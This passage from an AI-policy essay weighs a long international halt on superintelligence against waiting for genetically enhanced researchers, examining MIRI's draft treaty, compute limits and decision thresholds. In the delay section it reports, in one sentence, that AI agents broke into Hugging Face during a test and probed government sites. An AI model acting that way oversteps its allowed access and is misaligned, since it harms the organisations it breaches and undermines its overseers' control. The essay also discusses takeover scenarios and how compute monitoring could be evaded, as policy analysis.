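One commenter objects that the talk and the introduction were part of Yudkowsky's efforts to get people to take superintelligence seriously, and that he could have done this without trying to build anything. DeepMind also took a very different technical approach from MIRI's. This is a fair correction. The commenter adds that the other problems Dai raises would affect any project to build a superintelligence, and that a very bad plan can still be better than the alternatives.

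That reply answers someone who wants a different group to build the machine. But Dai wants people to pause or slow the whole transition, so the question is whether they can. The commenter thinks a permanent worldwide halt isn't feasible, and reads Yudkowsky as hoping for "maybe up to an extra decade or two". A halt that short would end before iterated selection produced its first researchers.

Most of Dai's objections also apply to enhanced researchers, who would be another small group relying on unsettled philosophy and asking for the world's trust. In the discussion, he says he would be more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers had examined a design over years or decades, as cryptographers do with new codes. A long halt would leave time for such a review whether or not anyone enhanced human intelligence.

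### The proposed treaty

The idea of limiting the computing power that developers use to train AI predates MIRI's drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combined a worldwide limit with review conferences at least once a year. Two later drafts are far more detailed. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades.

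Both drafts measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers must report their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
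| Any training above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These are low limits. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using today's AI, but no one could train another model on that scale.

To enforce the limits, governments need to know where the chips are. This is easier because few companies dominate the supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that TSMC uses. Inspectors would monitor chip factories and track sales. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many.

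An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would pass the threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would take two years to reach 10²⁴ and twenty to reach 10²⁵. A laboratory could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily, but it couldn't secretly train a frontier model with the methods of 2025.

Those methods will improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about a billion in 30 years, and the limits would be useless. If it halved every five years, it would fall by a factor of 64 over the same period. A legal training run would then achieve what now takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still beyond the scale of the original GPT-4.

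For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. One precedent for restricting research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which led to the doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone produces it. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. The treaty would still allow narrow AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

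The research restrictions matter most in a long halt and are the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips. The commenter who disputed Dai's argument believes that superintelligence needs ideas far more than computing power. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept that advances in AI could make it less effective, so a treaty becomes harder to enforce the longer governments delay it.

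Treaty members could impose sanctions on a country or group that tried to build a superintelligence anyway, then turn to sabotage or air strikes as a last resort. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons. Nobody could bomb an American or Chinese data centre with the same confidence, so the treaty would hold between those two countries only while both wanted it to.

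A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

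The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so an arms agreement can last as long as enhancing human intelligence would take. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived these exceptions, but a single exception to the AI treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be fatal if they are right about superintelligence.

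### How much delay is on offer?

AI companies slowed down in 2026, but only briefly. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models without setting an end date and planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

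Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also moved towards caution. Haggstrom had criticized his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for insisting that pushing AI forward was the only option. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast to proceed, and global cooperation. But he had in mind a delay of an "extra year or two".

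The US government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

The table compares these delays with two decades, the shortest time in which enhanced children could grow up. Scher and colleagues estimated the delays from a halt by the United States alone and from a joint halt by the United States and China, based on how soon the next competitor would catch up.

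| Delay | Length | Share of two decades |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August 2026 | Two weeks | 0.2 percent |
| The United States stops alone | About six months | 2.5 percent |
| Amodei's slower pace | One or two years | 5 to 10 percent |
| The United States and China stop, without enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years | About 10 percent |
| MIRI's treaty | Potentially decades | Enough, if it holds |

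An extra year or two could still help today's researchers test their systems, and it resembles the short pause that Bostrom's timing model often recommends. But it does almost nothing for enhancement, because a child born at the start of the delay would be only a year or two old when it ended.

MIRI admits that governments lack the will to adopt its treaty, but points out that this is often true of a policy until opinion suddenly shifts. A crisis, a near miss or a surge of public concern might change their minds. The break-in at Hugging Face was arguably such a near miss, and so far it has led only to pauses of weeks. A more serious incident could produce a stronger response, but there is no guarantee that governments would get such a warning and survive it.

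MIRI doesn't expect the United States and China to adopt the whole treaty at once. In its suggested sequence, they would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between their officials, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. Some of this has started. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They are still far from agreeing to limit training.

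### How a halt could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve evasion. Work might move to less cooperative countries or into secret programs, and countries might come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Scher and colleagues rely on chip tracking, short-notice inspections and the combined influence of the United States and China to prevent this. These are good answers while dangerous AI takes thousands of specialized chips, but they become weaker if decades of small improvements reduce that number.

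A second danger is that a pause could push AI development into the military. If a national moratorium exempted security agencies, AI work would shift towards weapons and away from public scrutiny, and a leader might find it easier to seize power. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic value and make countries race harder. The proposed treaty would have no such exemption, and Bostrom accepts that an international ban with effective verification might avoid the problem. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that governments have less reason to race than they think, because they underestimate the risks, overestimate the gains from winning, and neglect the alternatives. This would give governments a reason to want an agreement, but each would still need evidence that the others were complying.

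Progress during a ban could also make ending it more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while large training runs were banned, developers could use all those improvements at once when the ban ended. AI would then advance explosively, and people would have had no chance to adapt to the stages in between. In the worst case, the ban would last until people could run a superintelligence on home computers, and nobody could control it after that.

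MIRI's restrictions on chip and algorithm research are meant to prevent this. A commenter in *New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the treaty, adds that people who can decide how fast AI advances could also choose to advance slowly after the halt. This works if the halt ends by agreement. If the halt collapses in year 20 because a major power withdraws, nobody will be able to choose the pace, and every chip made for permitted uses will be available for the race.

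Enforcement might be oppressive. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed for a global ban could lead towards totalitarian government. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. Their limit of 16 chips would affect almost no households. Policing research is more intrusive, since it means monitoring what scientists study and publish, and doing so for a generation.

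Bostrom also warns that if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would do more good. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Bostrom's worry matters more to someone who expects plenty of warning.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new police powers and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so this safest kind of pause would be far too short to enhance human intelligence. The only kind that could last long enough carries the greatest danger of oppression and of becoming permanent.

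### A ban that never ends

On the total view, the worst outcome of a successful halt would be that it became permanent. Bostrom's figures imply about 10³⁰ future lives if biological humans settled the Virgo Supercluster for a billion years, compared with 10¹⁶ on Earth alone. A ban that kept humanity on Earth for good would allow only about one in 100 trillion of those lives, wasting nearly as much as immediate extinction. A 30-year halt would waste almost nothing.

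If superintelligence were banned, people could still pursue spaceflight and might manage to settle the stars. But background risk would keep accumulating in the meantime, with no Friendly AI to reduce it.

How much this danger should count against a halt depends on the chance of success with and without one. Suppose the chance is 50 percent today and would be 70 percent after a halt. Leaving other risks aside, the halt is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 29 percent. Someone who thinks the chance of success would rise only from 90 to 95 percent should accept no more than a 5 percent risk of permanence. Someone who thinks it would rise from 5 to 70 percent could accept even a 90 percent risk. The danger is therefore a good reason for optimists to be wary of a halt, but it gives people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares little reason to be.

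Bostrom describes two ways a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. In the first, people decide to wait a little longer each time a launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. The second could happen even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them might reasonably choose to wait a few more decades, leaving the decision to another generation with the same preference. Competition would normally break such a pattern, but an effective worldwide ban would remove the competition.

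Advocates of a halt say they don't want it to last forever. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* gives the aim as stopping the race first and safely building an aligned superintelligence later. *New cause area* makes a pause the top priority if AI is close, but adds that humanity will still need a way out in the long run, which enhancement is supposed to provide. The preamble to the book's treaty refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and the treaty's members would review it every three years.

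The treaty contains no plan for resuming, however. Yudkowsky and Soares left one out because governments can agree that the race should stop without agreeing on what should follow, and asking for both would make a treaty harder to reach. The commenter on *New report* thinks the omission matters little, since the treaty would create an international body with the power to change the rules.

That body could not by itself approve the launch of a Friendly AI, which is the last step of the enhancement-first route. The book's draft treaty defines a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A Friendly AI would probably have that ability even if it would never use it, so launching one would break the treaty. The governing council could raise the limits on training by majority vote, but changing the basic prohibition would take an amendment, which any member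 could block. In MIRI's version, the United States or China could block it.

Enhanced researchers might therefore solve the alignment problem and still need the consent of every government in the treaty to use their solution. An agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also let a single impatient government end the halt at any renewal, perhaps before those researchers had grown up.

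## When is waiting for enhancement the better choice?

The choice between the two routes depends on a few probabilities that nobody knows. The worked example below uses invented chances of success, but it can still show which of those probabilities matter most.

Suppose the direct route has a chance *p* of success today, and enhanced researchers launching after *T* years would have a chance *q*. With a background risk of *h* a year, waiting is better on the total view when

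*q* × e^(−*hT*) > *p*

This form of the break-even rule stays accurate over long waits. It leaves out astronomical waste, which over 30 years would change the answer by only a few millionths of a percentage point.

If *q* is 90 percent, *T* is 30 years and *h* is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 97 percent chance of surviving the wait, so waiting succeeds about 87 percent of the time. On the total view, people should wait unless a launch today is more than 87 percent likely to succeed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is high relative to other risks.

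### Counting the people who die waiting

On the person-affecting view, the main loss is the people who would die during those 30 years. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, that is about 53 percent of everyone now alive. Suppose, as in his model, that a failed launch kills everyone at once and a successful one gives the survivors another 1,400 years on average. Leaving background risk aside, waiting gives the average person

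- 21 years of life before the launch, plus
- 595 years after it, which is a 47 percent chance of being alive, times a 90 percent chance of success, times 1,400 years.

Waiting gives a total of 616 years, or 44 percent of 1,400. Launching today gives *p* × 1,400 years, so waiting is better only if *p* is below about 44 percent.

The two views lead to different choices when the chance that a launch today succeeds is between 44 and 87 percent. At 60 percent, launching now gives existing people an average of 840 years, compared with 616 if they wait, but waiting raises humanity's chance of a good future from 60 to 87 percent. On the person-affecting view, a 30-year wait isn't justified if today's chance is above 49 percent, even if enhanced builders would be certain to succeed.

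The disagreement is probably narrower than this, because the real death rate should stay near 1 percent a year for the next decade or two. At that rate, about 26 percent of people alive today would die during the wait, and the threshold would rise from 44 to 69 percent. If medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the halt began, the threshold would be 90 percent and the two views would nearly agree. Bostrom doubts that medicine could improve so quickly, since new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide.

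His other refinements matter less. With the original death rate, a 3 percent discount rate raises the threshold from 44 to 62 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold falls to 40 percent. Adding his allowance for risk aversion raises it to 50 percent.

Someone unsure which view is right could give the two views equal weight and measure each outcome under each view as a share of the value of certain success today. They would then wait if *p* were below about 66 percent. But neither view requires this method of comparison.

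### If the halt collapses

These thresholds assume that the halt holds for the full 30 years. Suppose it has an even chance of failing, and that a launch after that has only a 20 percent chance of success. The odds after a failed halt could be worse than today's, since *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war and a stock of unused computing power among the factors that could increase the risk from AI.

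The average chance of success is then 55 percent, or 53 percent after allowing for background risk. The total-view threshold therefore drops from 87 to 53 percent, and the person-affecting one from 44 to 27. Someone who holds the total view and gives a launch today a 60 percent chance would wait if the halt were certain to hold, but not if it were a coin toss. (These figures place the collapse at the end of the 30 years. An earlier one would barely change the total-view threshold, but could raise the person-affecting one to as much as 32 percent.)

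Not everyone would accept the 20 percent figure. Yudkowsky and Soares give today's builders "almost no chance of success" in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, and they would presumably say the same of people racing after a failed halt. Suppose *p* is 1 percent, a collapse is always fatal, the halt has a 20 percent chance of holding, and enhanced researchers have a 10 percent chance of success. Waiting still gives a 1.9 percent chance of success, nearly double that of launching today. It is also better for existing people, who would get an average of 14 years from a launch today but 21 from a 30-year halt, even if everyone died at the end of it. Someone this pessimistic can therefore doubt that enhancement will work and still favour the halt.

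A 50 percent chance of collapse over 30 years corresponds to a risk of about 2.3 percent a year. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for enhanced embryos to help, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers higher annual chances of AGI arriving, 5 and 10 percent. If AGI were just as likely to arrive during a halt, the halt would have only a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years at the first rate and a 4 percent chance at the second. With the other figures unchanged, people who hold the total view should wait only if *p* is below about 34 percent at the first rate or 22 percent at the second.

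If the halt could collapse, the length of the wait matters even on the total view. When the halt is certain to hold, cutting the wait from 30 years to 20 raises the threshold by only one percentage point. When it has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the same cut raises the threshold from 34 to 44 percent. Benson-Tilsen similarly calculates that if enhancement made people able to prevent catastrophe in 40 years instead of 50, existential risk would fall by about 5 percentage points if AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and by about 1 point if it has a 10 percent chance. He adds that if enhancement is the only long-term way to prevent catastrophe, speeding it up by a year is worth as much as extending a pause by a year.

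An effective treatment for adults would shorten the wait most, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would arrive sooner than enhanced children unless there were an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Each trial might take months or years and yield very little data, and researchers can't use animals to find out whether a treatment makes people more intelligent. By contrast, geneticists can already learn from natural variation among billions of people. His argument is a good reason not to assume a wait of only five or ten years, though he says he could easily be wrong.

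### Which number matters most?

The table changes one number at a time from the starting case. Each percentage is the highest chance of success today at which waiting is still better.

| What changes | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 44% |
| The wait is 20 years | 88% | 56% |
| The wait is 50 years | 86% | 28% |
| Background risk is 0.01% a year | 90% | 44% |
| Background risk is 1% a year | 67% | 44% |
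| Enhanced researchers succeed 70% of the time | 68% | 35% |
| Enhanced researchers succeed 50% of the time | 49% | 25% |
| The halt fails half the time | 53% | 27% |
| People die at 1% a year | 87% | 69% |

(The person-affecting column leaves out background risk. Including it would lower that threshold to 43 percent in the starting case and to 33 percent if the risk were 1 percent a year.)

On the total view, the chance that waiting ends in success matters most. It depends on how good the enhanced researchers are and how likely the halt is to last until they are ready. Lowering *q* by one percentage point lowers the threshold by almost one point, while waiting ten more years lowers it by less than one point if the halt holds. Background risk matters much less unless it is close to 1 percent a year, which is about fourteen times Ord's estimate for causes other than AI.

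On the person-affecting view, the length of the wait and the death rate matter most. Waiting ten more years lowers the threshold by about nine points, from 44 to 35 percent, while reducing *q* by ten points lowers it by about five.

There is therefore hardly any direct evidence for the most important number on the total view. A commenter in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that *q* might be no higher than *p*, because existing geniuses have done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI. Choosing embryos for good judgement as well as intelligence might help, but the commenter sees no reason to expect parents to choose children who would reduce the danger more often than children who would add to it. If *q* is no higher than *p*, any wait is a mistake on both views, unless *p* is so low that people gain more from the ordinary years before a launch than from the launch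 itself.

The example already grants much of what the commenter disputes, because it assumes that a halt has kept dangerous AI work from benefiting.

### What the comparison leaves out

In the example, every launch either succeeds completely or is worth nothing, but *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that a future under an AI takeover could still have great moral value. If a takeover were worth half as much as success, the total-view threshold would fall only from 87 to 84 percent. If it were worth 90 percent as much, the threshold would fall to 61 percent. If it were worth more than about 97 percent as much, waiting would never be worthwhile, because an ordinary catastrophe during the wait would be a much greater loss than a takeover. The objection therefore matters only to someone who expects the AI's civilization to be nearly as good as a successful human one.

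Waiting could also make a successful future better or worse. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a later transition to advanced AI would give society more time to deal with other problems that come with the transition, but authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future. The total-view threshold would rise to 96 percent if waiting made a successful future 10 percent better, and fall to 79 percent if waiting made it 10 percent worse. Either change is larger than the effect of 30 years of background risk, and nobody knows which is more likely.

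The example also assumes that all the improvement during the halt comes from enhancement. Today's researchers and their successors could keep studying alignment for the same 30 years. Suppose *p* is 50 percent now and they could raise it to 80 percent without enhancement. On the total view, the halt alone would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 78 percent, after allowing for background risk, and enhancement would add only about ten more points. That would still be a large benefit, but the case for a long halt would not depend mainly on enhanced people.

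Present researchers could also delay launch for five years and use AI assistants to improve the odds. Suppose this could raise the chance of success from 40 percent today to 70 percent. For existing people, the five-year delay is then the best option. With Bostrom's death rate, it gives them an average of 870 years of life, compared with 616 from waiting for enhanced researchers and 560 from launching now. On the total view, waiting for enhancement is still best if the halt is certain to hold, because its chance of success is 87 percent. If the halt has an even chance of collapsing, waiting for enhancement has only a 53 percent chance of success, and the five-year delay is better.

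Finally, people would learn things during the wait and could change their plans, as they do in Bostrom's model with safety tests. Suppose *p* is 70 percent, and enhanced researchers are equally likely to have a 90 or a 50 percent chance of success. Committing to the full 30 years gives a 68 percent chance of success, so launching now looks slightly better on the total view. But suppose laboratory results will show after ten years which chance enhanced researchers would have, and if it is 50 percent, people can launch then, still with a 70 percent chance. Waiting for those results gives a 78 percent chance overall. People get that benefit only if they can end the halt when the evidence favors launching, and a treaty that any member can refuse to amend might not allow this.

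Learning could also make the wait longer. If enhanced researchers found in year 30 that alignment was still too hard, they might keep the ban in force or work on further enhancement. On the person-affecting view, waiting would become easier to justify as the halt went on. If today's builders have a 50 percent chance of success that never changes, people should launch now instead of waiting 30 years. But after 15 years of waiting, the threshold for launching immediately would be 63 percent for the people then alive, so they should wait the remaining 15.
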